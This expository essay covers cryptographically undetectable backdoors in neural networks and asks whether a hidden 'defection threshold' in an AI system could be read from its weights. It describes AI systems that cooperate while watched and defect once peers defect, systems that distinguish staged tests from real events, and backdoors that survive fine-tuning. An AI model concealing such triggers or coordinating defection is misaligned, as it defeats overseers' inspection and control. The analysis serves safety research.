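# Undetectable backdoors and whether a model's hidden defection threshold can be read

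## What it means for a trigger or a threshold to be unreadable

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values, running the network on many examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs are right. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output on any input, but the weights come with no explanation of what the network will do or why. A network can therefore behave in ways that ordinary testing does not reveal. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain rare inputs and normally on all others. A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that sets off the backdoored behaviour.

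*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests the classifier on applications it had held back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, produces an approval, and it sells these changes to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. The paper formally defines a backdoor as two algorithms. One trains the model *h* and also outputs a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any application *x* into a nearby application *x′* for which *h*(*x′*) = −*h*(*x*), where +1 and −1 stand for the two verdicts.

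The bank's spot checks fail because the trigger is so rare. If one application in a billion happens to contain it, ten thousand test cases have about a one in a hundred thousand chance of including it.

### Thresholds that nobody planted

Snoogle planted its trigger on purpose, but a condition for changing sides can also exist without anyone having planted it. Social scientists have studied such conditions in people. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did so himself. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added that people who dislike their government tend to misrepresent their preference in public while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. As a result, a government can look unshakeable until a slight rise in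 visible opposition carries a few people past their thresholds, and their defection carries others past theirs. Kuran's main case is Iran, where a CIA study of September 1977 found the Shah's position very secure, sixteen months before the monarchy ended.

AI systems might behave similarly, cooperating until enough others stop. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes systems that training has left with a tendency to seek influence, and that make themselves useful and look innocuous while this serves them. He argues that their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and that they then stop behaving as intended. A few failures after a local shock, such as a cyberattack or a conflict between states, could then set off more. This is a conjecture, and Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce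 such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

An AI system that has cooperated so far has a latent defection threshold if it would stop cooperating once some quantity it perceives passes a certain level. The quantity might be the share of other systems that have already defected, or the chance that human operators could still regain control.

Watching the system cooperate does not reveal its threshold for defecting. Suppose that it cooperates while the share of defectors it perceives is below τ and stops once the share reaches τ. Operators who have seen only shares of up to 3% can conclude only that τ is above 3%. A system with τ at 5%, one with τ at 60% and one that would never defect all leave the same record. Granovetter argued that people's thresholds are also hard to measure with confidence before the behaviour occurs, because they are dispositions. A rough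 estimate may not be enough either. In his best-known example, a hundred people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot stops at one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Asking people about their preferences can't replace observing their behavior, because people who falsify their preferences will answer falsely. Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, concludes that people's true preferences and thresholds are probably impossible to observe under oppression. With software, operators can also stage the situation, for instance by feeding the system a forged report that 60% of its peers have defected. The test is informative only if the system responds to the forgery as it would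 to the real event. A system that can tell the two apart may keep cooperating in every test.

This is why people hope to read the threshold from the weights. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran remarked that political upheavals would surprise no one if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. The developer of an AI system has something similar, because it holds every number on which the system's behaviour depends. But an inspector should not expect to find τ stored as one of those numbers. Granovetter stressed that a person's riot threshold is not fixed from one riot to the next, because it results from the costs and benefits of each situation. Likewise, the weights determine how a system responds to each situation it might meet, and a threshold is a property of that whole pattern of responses.

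The link between planted triggers and unplanted thresholds comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers the possibility that an AI system learns what its training rewards and performs well by that standard unless it sees clues that it has left its training environment. ARC calls the inputs that contain such clues defection triggers. In the analogy, a robustly aligned model, which has no such triggers, corresponds to the original, unmodified model, and a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one. A latent defection threshold would then correspond to a family of triggers, made up of all the inputs from which the system would infer that the quantity has passed τ. The main difference, as ARC notes, is that ordinary training produces the deceptively aligned model whereas an adversary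 produces the backdoored one, so the analogy treats training as if it were an adversary.

### Three questions for an inspector

Whoever examines a model for a trigger or threshold (the inspector, from here on) may be trying to answer any of these:

- Does this model have a trigger at all?
- What is the trigger?
- Is the input now before the model a trigger?

ARC calls work on the first question static detection, because it involves examining the model without regard to any particular input. It calls work on the last question dynamic detection, also known as runtime detection.

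An inspector who holds a working trigger knows that the model has a backdoor, but may also know this without being able to find a trigger. One of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An inspector who opens that model may well see that it has a backdoor, and can test whether a given input sets it off, but has no feasible way of producing an input that does.

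A defection threshold is also more useful to know in advance than to detect at runtime. If operators learn in advance that a system would defect once a tenth of its peers had done so, they have time to retrain it or limit what it controls. With runtime detection, they get the warning only after that tenth has defected. They may still be able to stop the next defection, but they would not have known beforehand how fragile the arrangement was.

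### What the proofs measure

Cryptographers have turned the first question into mathematics, and their results depend on a handful of definitions.

An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size *n* of the problem, for example as *n*³, which is a million steps when *n* = 100. An exhaustive search through 2ⁿ possibilities is not efficient. With *n* = 100, it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The guarantees usually hold for "sufficiently large" *n*, so a theorem like this does not by itself establish how long a search would take in a network of a particular size.

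The *clean reference* is the distribution of honest models from which a backdoored model is supposed to be indistinguishable. Training involves chance, so the same procedure on the same data yields different weights each time. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare an honest training algorithm with a backdooring one and ask whether anyone can tell the resulting models apart. Undetectability in this sense is always relative to the clean reference, so a backdoor may be undetectable when compared with one kind of honest model but obvious when compared with another.

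An inspector's *advantage* measures how well it tells the two apart. In the proofs the inspector is an algorithm, called a distinguisher, that receives one model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

|Pr[output 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[output 1 on a clean model]|.

An inspector that flags 56% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.06. On an even mixture of the two, it is right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a flag from this inspector raises the probability that the flagged model has one from 1% to about 1.1%. An inspector that flags everything catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero. An advantage of 0.06 can still be useful across many models. Someone testing a thousand independently trained models from one honest supplier would expect about 500 flags, give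 or take about 16, so 560 would stand out. That would be evidence against the supplier, but it would not show whether any particular model had a backdoor.

The cryptographic definitions therefore require every efficient inspector's advantage to be much smaller than 0.06. It must be *negligible*, which means that as *n* grows it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on for every fixed power of *n*. The advantage then remains negligible even if the inspector tests polynomially many models.

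No one can yet prove such a statement outright. Each proof rests on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. The most general one is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The standard candidate is multiplication, because a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that all cryptographic protocols rely on one-way functions, so a backdoor that needs only this assumption stays hidden for as long as any cryptography is possible. Other proofs assume the hardness of particular problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional lattice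 (a regular grid of points). The proofs work by reduction, showing that anyone who had an efficient inspector with more than negligible advantage could use it to build an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. If no such algorithm exists, the inspector can't exist either.

Undetectability also depends on how much the inspector may see and compute. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish *black-box* undetectability, where the inspector can only submit inputs and look at outputs, from *white-box* undetectability, where it also has all the weights. The white-box guarantee is stronger because an inspector with the weights can still run the model on any input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also drop the limit on computation. They measure the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which equals the largest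 advantage any inspector could have in telling them apart, however long it ran.

| Kind of undetectability | What the inspector has | Limit on its computation | Advantage it may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to its own queries | Polynomial time | Negligible |
| White-box | All the weights | Polynomial time | Negligible |
| Statistical, as in Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | None | A small stated amount |

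The last column matters when comparing the results because a statistical guarantee holds against more powerful inspectors, but the small advantage it allows them may not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Four senses of "cannot be read"

Calling a trigger or a threshold unreadable may mean, first, that the information is absent from what the inspector has. A record of past behaviour does not reveal a threshold that events never reached. Even the full weights may lack the information if the point of defection depends on something outside them, such as instructions the system will only receive later. In these cases the inspector needs another source of information, and more computation does not help.

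A trigger or threshold may also be unreadable because no efficient algorithm can extract it, even though the information is present in the weights. Weights determine a model's response to every input, so an inspector with unlimited time could try all inputs up to a given length and find whatever is there. Whether information is missing or only hard to extract can depend on what the inspector wants to know, as the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues shows. Their backdoor is a secret that lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one to which the model gives almost the same output. Honest models of the same kind also contain such pairs, but no efficient algorithm can find them, whereas the dishonest trainer knows where some of them are. The weights therefore contain almost no information about whether anyone planted a secret, but they fully determine the pairs, which exhaustive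 search would find.

A much weaker claim is that known methods fail. ARC observes that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people trying to understand them. This describes the current state of interpretability research, the attempt to work out from a network's insides how it reaches its outputs, and a better method could change it. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that in most experimental work on backdoors, "undetectable" has only this weaker, colloquial sense, and that the result can be a cycle in which each new attack beats the existing defences until a new defence beats the attack.

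Finally, perhaps nobody has searched enough, and an existing method would succeed with more time, computing power or test cases. The bank is in this position if Snoogle's trigger turns up once in a billion applications, since ten billion made-up applications would almost certainly include it. If the trigger turns up once in 2²⁵⁶, random testing will never find it. The bank's ten thousand test cases would almost certainly come back clean either way, so the bank cannot tell from them which is true.

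## A backdoor that only a digital signature can open

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues begins with a simple way for Snoogle to make a trigger as rare as it likes. Snoogle divides an input's numbers into *n* groups and picks a secret string of *n* random bits, one for each group. The altered model checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. If the pattern matches the secret string in every group, the sign of one further number determines the output. Otherwise the model returns the original classifier's output. Snoogle can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, so it can trigger the backdoor in any application with a few small changes.

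An input chosen without knowledge of the string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 128 there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings. A billion test cases would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including the right one, and trying every string at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. This estimate needs no hardness assumption, because the tester learns almost nothing from a failed guess about where to look next.

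But anyone can use the secret string if they read it inside the model or work it out from enough doctored applications. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the secret string with a digital signature.

### How the signature controls the verdict

A digital signature scheme has three parts. A key generator produces a signing key, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which anyone may have. A signing algorithm uses the signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for a given message. A verification algorithm uses the verification key to accept or reject a purported signature on a message.

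Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. A forger gets the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages of its choice as it has time for. It wins if it then produces a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. Results from around 1990 show that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, so the backdoor needs no stronger assumption.

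The backdoored model *h*′ reads its input as three pieces: *w*, which is most of the application; a single bit *y*; and a final stretch of *n* bits, *σ*. Its output is

- (−1)ʸ, if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*);
- *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), the original classifier's verdict, if it is not.

To get an application approved, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, signs (*w*, 0) with its secret key and writes the signature over the last *n* bits. The output is then +1, whatever the original classifier would have returned. At most *n* + 1 bits change. The input needs that many spare bits, so the method works on a photograph but may not work on a short loan form.

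### Why testing finds nothing

The models *h* and *h*′ give the same answer on every input without a valid signature. An efficient tester that relies on the answers to its own queries therefore cannot tell them apart until it submits an input with a valid signature. Its advantage in distinguishing them is at most the probability that it submits such an input.

A forger who has only the verification key could train a classifier, add the signature check and run the tester on the result. The forger can answer all the tester's queries, because computing *h*′ requires no secret. The forger also checks each query for a valid signature, and the first one found is a forgery. A tester with an advantage of 0.06 would therefore give the forger a success rate of at least 6%, so no such tester exists if the scheme is unforgeable.

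The forger in this argument has the complete description of *h*′ and could give it to the tester. So even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the two models differ. The theorem guarantees black-box undetectability relative to the output of honest training, and it holds for every training procedure. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the original on ordinary data, up to a negligible difference.

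Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested a backdoor of this kind on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a clean model classified 92.26% of test images correctly. The backdoored model scored 92.29% when the images carried a message and signature in the wrong place, and 0.80% when they carried them in the right place. On the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. With one signature scheme, however, extracting the message and signature from the image made a run take up to 25.8 times as long as a run of the clean model. A client who timed the answers would therefore have a clue to the backdoor, though the definition of black-box access does not include timing.

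The proof also assumes that inputs are strings of bits, whereas most networks accept any real number. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest letting the sign of each number stand for a bit. That works if the network has units that jump from 0 to 1, but many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(*x*, 0) and can produce only continuous functions. Shamir points out in *Deep Neural Cryptography* that no continuous function can turn every input into a clean 0 or 1.

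His simplest example is a single ReLU unit that outputs 1 for one particular string of *n* bits and 0 for every other string. A tester who can submit only bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries to find the string. If real numbers are allowed, the tester can start with 0.5 in every position and raise one position at a time by *n*. The output is positive only if the bit in that position is 1, so *n* queries reveal the whole string. For *n* = 128, this replaces the 10²²-year search with 128 queries.

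Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AES, a standard cipher, in the paper of the same name. They built the cipher as a ReLU network in the most natural way and recovered its secret key with a 100% success rate. A signature check contains no secret key to recover, but it might accept a string of fractions that is not a signature. Finding a differing input would then not require forging a signature, so the reduction would fail.

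Gerault and colleagues also give a repair, which rounds most input values to 0 or 1 and forces the output to zero if any value lies in a band around the middle. Shamir states that anyone who finds an input that a repaired network accepts can also find a valid signature. However, *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, September 2026) showed that the repair is secure for exact real numbers but not for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Kim and Lee recovered a key from the protected version of AES with 128 queries. An extra step blocks their attack, but they leave open whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. These attacks concern ciphers, and none of them opens a signature backdoor, but they mean that the guarantee for a real network depends on how its builder implements the check.

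### What Snoogle's customers can learn

Every customer of the profile-cleaning service receives a working trigger. If a single secret value activated the backdoor, a customer could use it to start a rival service. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives this as the reason for adding signatures. Each signature covers the rest of the customer's application, so it is invalid when copied onto someone else's.

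Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two observers. The first has the backdoored model and can have Snoogle doctor any applications it chooses, picking each after seeing the earlier results. The second has only the model. Both try to produce two nearby inputs that get opposite verdicts, and the first may not reuse a doctored application it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for any efficient observer of the first kind, some efficient observer of the second kind is as likely to succeed, up to a negligible difference. The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have such pairs, called adversarial examples, even without a backdoor, and an observer might find one without Snoogle's help.

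In the proof, the second observer generates its own pair of keys and puts its verification key into a copy of the model. It then runs the first observer's method on that copy, signing any applications the method needs doctored. The method has only a negligible probability of forging a new valid signature. If it doesn't forge one, the pair of inputs it finds doesn't depend on a signature and also works on the original model, so seeing doctored applications gave the first observer no advantage.

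### Why further training may not remove it

A bank that cannot find a backdoor might still hope to destroy it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If moving a weight slightly would not change the error, that weight stays where it is.

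The bank's new examples contain no valid signatures, so the signature check rejects all of them. If the check ends in a unit that outputs exactly zero for a rejection, and still does so when a weight inside the check changes slightly, the gradient for those weights is zero. Fine-tuning then adjusts the classifier and leaves the backdoor intact. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of their construction behave this way.

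They also prove a much more general theorem, that any network *N* can be rewritten as a network *N*′ that gives the same output on every input and that gradient descent does not change. *N*′ contains three copies of *N* and an extra layer that takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight in one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. A small change to a weight in the voting layer has no effect either. The layer outputs 1 if the three votes add up to at least 3/2, but because the copies always agree, the votes add up to either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those would give the same result. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, the gradient is zero and the network stays as it is, however many steps the bank runs and whatever measure of error it applies to the outputs.

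The theorem is a weaker obstacle to real fine-tuning than it sounds. A bank would notice that its new model was not learning anything, though it could not detect the plain signature backdoor this way, because that classifier still learns. The theorem also does not cover the penalty for large weights that many training procedures add, which shrinks every weight regardless of the outputs.

Training a new network from scratch on the old one's answers is more promising. Ngo and colleagues also used signatures for a watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner prove the model is theirs. They acknowledge that the watermark does not protect against someone who trains a copy on the model's predictions. Such a copy should also lose a signature backdoor, because the answers to unsigned inputs contain no trace of it.

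### Reading a condition and meeting it

So far the bank has not searched the weights for the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check in the weights. But for one lattice-based signature scheme, they show how to fit the check into a network of only four layers, so adding it to a deeper classifier need not increase the classifier's depth. They expect the result to look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that an inspector would miss the backdoor. The same paper has such a proof for its white-box constructions, but with those, a single doctored input reveals the secret.

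An inspector who recognises the circuit can read the full condition for triggering the backdoor, which is that the last *n* bits must be a valid signature, under this verification key, of everything before them. Reading a condition is usually enough to meet it. If the circuit checked whether the requested amount ended in 7341, the inspector could enter such an amount and get the loan approved. But reading the signature condition does not help the inspector meet it, because the definition of unforgeability already assumes that the forger has the verification key.

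The same gap appears in *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes a hypothetical model that behaves badly only once somebody has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody had factored when the post appeared. During training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. Even if the adversary understands the model perfectly, it can't find one without factoring the number. The model will still misbehave after deployment if the factors ever become available.

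Testers who rely on provoking the bad behaviour will therefore fail against a condition like this, however well they understand it. But if the bank can read the condition, it could run the signature check on each incoming application and set aside any that pass. It could also remove the circuit, or edit a copy of the model so that the check always accepts and see what the backdoor does. The LessWrong post similarly suggests that the adversary might get some limited ability to modify the model's internals, because it could then make a circuit that activates only when given the factors activate without them.

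If operators could read the condition that triggers a system's latent defection, they would have the advance warning they need. Confirming that condition by experiment could be harder. If the system counted only defection reports signed by its peers, operators without the peers' signing keys could not trigger it with forged reports. They would have to trust their reading of the weights or edit the system to skip the signature check.

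## A backdoor hidden in random weights

An inspector who opens a model with the signature backdoor can recognise the circuit that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two backdoors that have no such circuit. Snoogle runs exactly the training algorithm the bank asked for, on the bank's data, and cheats only when it draws the algorithm's random numbers. Honest and backdoored models then have the same layout, and the weights in both look like noise. These are the paper's white-box results, and they hold even if the inspector also has the training data.

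### A network of random cosines

The first construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of *m* units. Unit *i* has a list *g*ᵢ of *D* random weights, one for each number in the input *x*. Each weight is an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit also has a random offset *b*ᵢ between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩. It then adds the offset and takes a cosine. The classifier's verdict is the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines:

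*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ and leaves the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ unchanged. Training is fast because it only involves finding a good weighted sum of fixed cosines. The classifier can still learn complicated boundaries because the cosines are nonlinear.

### A shift that flips every cosine

With the factor of 2π, a cosine repeats each time its argument grows by 1 and changes sign when the argument grows by a half. For example,

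cos(2π(*t* + 3.5)) = cos(2π*t* + 7π) = −cos(2π*t*).

The three whole periods change nothing, and the remaining half period reverses the sign.

Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers *s* and draws the hidden weights so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 3.5, which can differ between units. To doctor an application *x*, Snoogle adds *s* to it. Since ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x* + *s*⟩ = ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩, the input to every cosine shifts by a whole number of periods plus about half a period. All the cosines change sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the verdict flips. This works for any output weights, so Snoogle can train those honestly.

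The flip is approximate. If each ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is within ε of a half-integer, each cosine differs from its exact opposite by at most 2πε. If the squares of the output weights sum to 1, the whole sum is off by at most 2πε√*m*. With a million units and ε = 10⁻⁶, that bound is about 0.006. The proof assumes that the sum is never too close to zero on a valid input, and it sets ε small enough that the error cannot change the sign.

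For any whole number *c*, Snoogle can choose a shift *s* that changes only about *D*^(1/*c*) of the input's *D* numbers and has length 2*D*^(1/(2*c*)). In a network with 10,000 inputs and *c* = 2, the shift changes 100 numbers and has length 20. The weights on the other 9,900 inputs are ordinary Gaussian draws.

### Why the weights look like noise

The hiding rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of *d* independent standard Gaussian numbers and *z* lies between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities for *z*:

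- *z* is uniformly random and has nothing to do with *y*.
- *z* = γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1), where *u* is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a number no smaller than 2√*d*, and *e* is a small Gaussian error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part.

The solver has to decide which kind of pairs it has.

The backdoor uses *s* = γ*u* and only those lists *y* whose *z* is close to 1/2, which makes ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ close to a half-integer, as required. These lists lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to *s*, and researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues adapt a proof by Bruna and colleagues to show that telling these lists from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as CLWE.

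CLWE is in turn at least as hard as two problems about lattices. One is to decide whether the shortest vector in a given *n*-dimensional lattice is shorter than some length *l* or at least α*l*, where α grows polynomially with *n*. The other is to find *n* independent lattice vectors, each at most a polynomial factor longer than necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems has no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. This hardness result is worst-case, meaning that an efficient solver for random CLWE samples would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems on every lattice, including the hardest. A later proof replaced the quantum step with a classical one, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues recount in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable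 Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026).

Suppose some efficient inspector could tell Snoogle's models from honest ones with an advantage of 0.06. Someone who wants to know whether a batch of lists is Gaussian or pancake-shaped could use the lists as hidden weights, run the rest of the training on the bank's data and show the inspector the result. The result is exactly an honest model if the lists are Gaussian and exactly a backdoored one if they are pancake-shaped, so the inspector would tell the two kinds of list apart with the same advantage. An efficient way to do that would also give an efficient way to solve the lattice problems, so if those problems are hard, no such inspector exists.

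In the example with 10,000 inputs, the proof relies on a CLWE problem in only 100 dimensions, because the other 9,900 weights per unit are plain noise. Changing fewer numbers makes a doctored application look more natural, but it also lowers the dimension of the CLWE problem that protects the secret.

### What a spectral test sees

Spectral tests, a common way to look for tampering, don't require solving a lattice problem, but they don't detect the layers. They measure how much a set of vectors varies in each direction and look for a direction that stands out. Along the secret direction, the weights cluster in narrow layers, but the number of weights in each layer follows the bell curve, so the mean is still almost exactly 0 and the variance almost exactly 1. When *s* has length 20, the layers are only 0.05 apart, and a measurement that averages over such small gaps gives the same result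 as it would for ordinary random weights.

Someone who knows *s* can detect the bands by averaging cos(2π⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩) over the units, which gives a value close to −1 instead of 0. But a guess that misses *s* by a vector of length 1, which can be an error of only three degrees, adds a different random amount to each product. These amounts are typically about a whole period, so the average goes back to 0. An inspector who tries one direction after another therefore can't tell whether the guesses are getting closer to *s*.

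Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a spectral test that found the backdoor would also solve CLWE efficiently. There is also evidence for CLWE's hardness that does not depend on lattices, because researchers had already proved that any algorithm limited to estimating averages over the data needs more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems.

The weights do contain the information, however. In an honest network with a million units, a given shift would pass the half-integer test with probability (2 × 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, so such a network almost certainly contains no shift that passes. An inspector with unlimited time could search for one and tell from the result whether Snoogle had cheated. The secret is safe only because the search takes too much computation. The later construction by Bogdanov and colleagues stays hidden even from inspectors with unlimited computation.

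### The version with ReLU units

The second construction uses ReLU units instead of cosines. The honest network draws its hidden weights from the standard Gaussian distribution as before, averages max(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩, 0) over all the units and approves the application if the average exceeds a cutoff. Snoogle picks a secret unit vector ν that involves only *k* of the *D* inputs. It then draws weights whose variance is 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Statisticians call this a spike in the covariance, and the spike is sparse because ν involves few inputs.

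To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds λν to the application for some number λ. The products ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ then spread more widely around zero. The units set negative products to zero, so a wider spread raises their average output. If the products have standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The trigger can only turn refusals into approvals.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, fails here because there are too few weight vectors. If the network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, chance alone makes the measured variance of honest weights range from about 0 to about 4 depending on the direction, so a true variance of 1.1 does not stand out. Even an inspector who knows that the spike involves 40 inputs would have about 10¹¹² possible sets of inputs to test. Detecting a spike like this is the *sparse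 PCA* problem.

Brennan and Bresler tied the difficulty of sparse PCA to the planted clique problem. In a random graph on *n* points, each pair of points is joined with probability 1/2. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. The problem is to tell a random graph from one in which somebody has chosen *k* points and joined them all. A random graph on a million points almost never has a clique of more than 40, so a clique of 250 would almost certainly have been planted. But if *k* grows more slowly than √*n*, for example as *n*^0.4 (about 250 for a million points), nobody knows an efficient way to find the clique. The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the two kinds of graph apart in this case.

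The word "reliably" makes this guarantee weaker than the one for cosines. Anyone can count the joined pairs. In the example, the clique adds about 15,600 pairs to a total that varies by about 350,000 from graph to graph, so counting them gives an advantage of about 0.02. This advantage tends to zero as *n* grows, but only in proportion to *n*^−0.2, so it is not negligible.

The ReLU network has a similar leak, because the spike makes the sum of the squared weights slightly too large. With as many units as inputs and θ = 0.1, an inspector who checks this sum gains an advantage of about 0.03. Snoogle can reduce this advantage by using a weaker spike in larger networks. It must do so if *k* grows more slowly than √*D*, because otherwise the weights on those *k* inputs would eventually look too large individually. But the trigger needs λ to be greater than 1/θ, so a negligible spike would require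 an impractically large shift. The advantage can therefore tend to zero but cannot become negligible, so this version does not meet the formal definition in Goldwasser and colleagues' own paper. They only sketch this version, to show that the method is not specific to cosines.

### What the construction needs

Snoogle can plant either backdoor by tampering only with a random number generator. A bank might insist on a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran a particular algorithm on particular data, but Snoogle could provide one and still deliver a backdoored model unless the proof also covers where the random numbers came from. As a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor, the bank could draw the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with Snoogle through a coin-flipping protocol. This suits a bank that is only buying computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the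 problem much harder if the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise to choose the training method.

Both networks have one hidden layer, and training never changes its weights. Most neural networks also start with random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts every layer, which could easily undo the cosine backdoor. When *s* has length 20, moving a unit's weights by 0.0125 in the direction of *s* shifts its cosine a quarter of a period from where it must be for the trigger to work. That is a tiny change, since the full list of 10,000 weights has a length of about 100. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can be made to survive further training. Other researchers have since tried to hide sparse PCA spikes in classifiers that are already trained. This restriction to unchanged weights matters for a latent defection threshold, because training would have to produce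 the threshold in weights that it does change.

The trigger is also easy to copy. A customer who has an application from before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get *s*, which works on everyone else's application too. The signature backdoor prevents this, but its circuit is visible to anyone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether a natural training method allows a backdoor that is both hidden in the weights and impossible to copy. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use may reveal the backdoor, because a bank that keeps its records could find the same difference between many otherwise unrelated applications.

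### How much the key is worth

Goldwasser and colleagues claimed that the key is hidden and also gives its holder unusual power. They argued that ordinary adversarial examples, which arise without a backdoor, require a change to the input of length around √*D*, which is 100 for a network with 10,000 inputs, whereas the backdoor requires a far smaller change. They also concluded that if a training method produced robust classifiers, meaning ones without adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier that looks robust to every efficient inspector but has an adversarial example next to every input.

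Bogdanov and colleagues dispute the power of the cosine version. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with the best that any efficient outsider can do without the key. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an ability that others lack. They report that the cosine version's strength is below 1, so an outsider can efficiently outdo the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn in a footnote, but do not give a proof or describe the outsider's method.

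The network's formula suggests that an outsider could do it by changing a single input number by about 1. This moves the argument of each cosine by that unit's weight for that input, a random amount that is typically about one period, so the new sum is roughly as likely to be positive as negative. If the verdict stays the same, the outsider can try a different change, and two attempts should be enough on average. The key holder in the example changes 100 numbers, with a shift 20 times as long.

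The experiment by Collins and colleagues is consistent with this. None of their statistical tests distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. But the networks were small, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. When the weights were drawn close enough to the half-integers, the real key reversed more than 99% of classifications, but a random fake key also reversed about half.

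The key to the ReLU version gives even less advantage. The proof assumes inputs of length 1, so with θ = 0.1 the shift must be about ten times as long as the application it is added to. Adding 10ν raises the average output from 0.4 to about 4.2. Adding almost any other vector of length 10 raises it to about 4.0, and someone without the key could close that gap by making the shift 5% longer.

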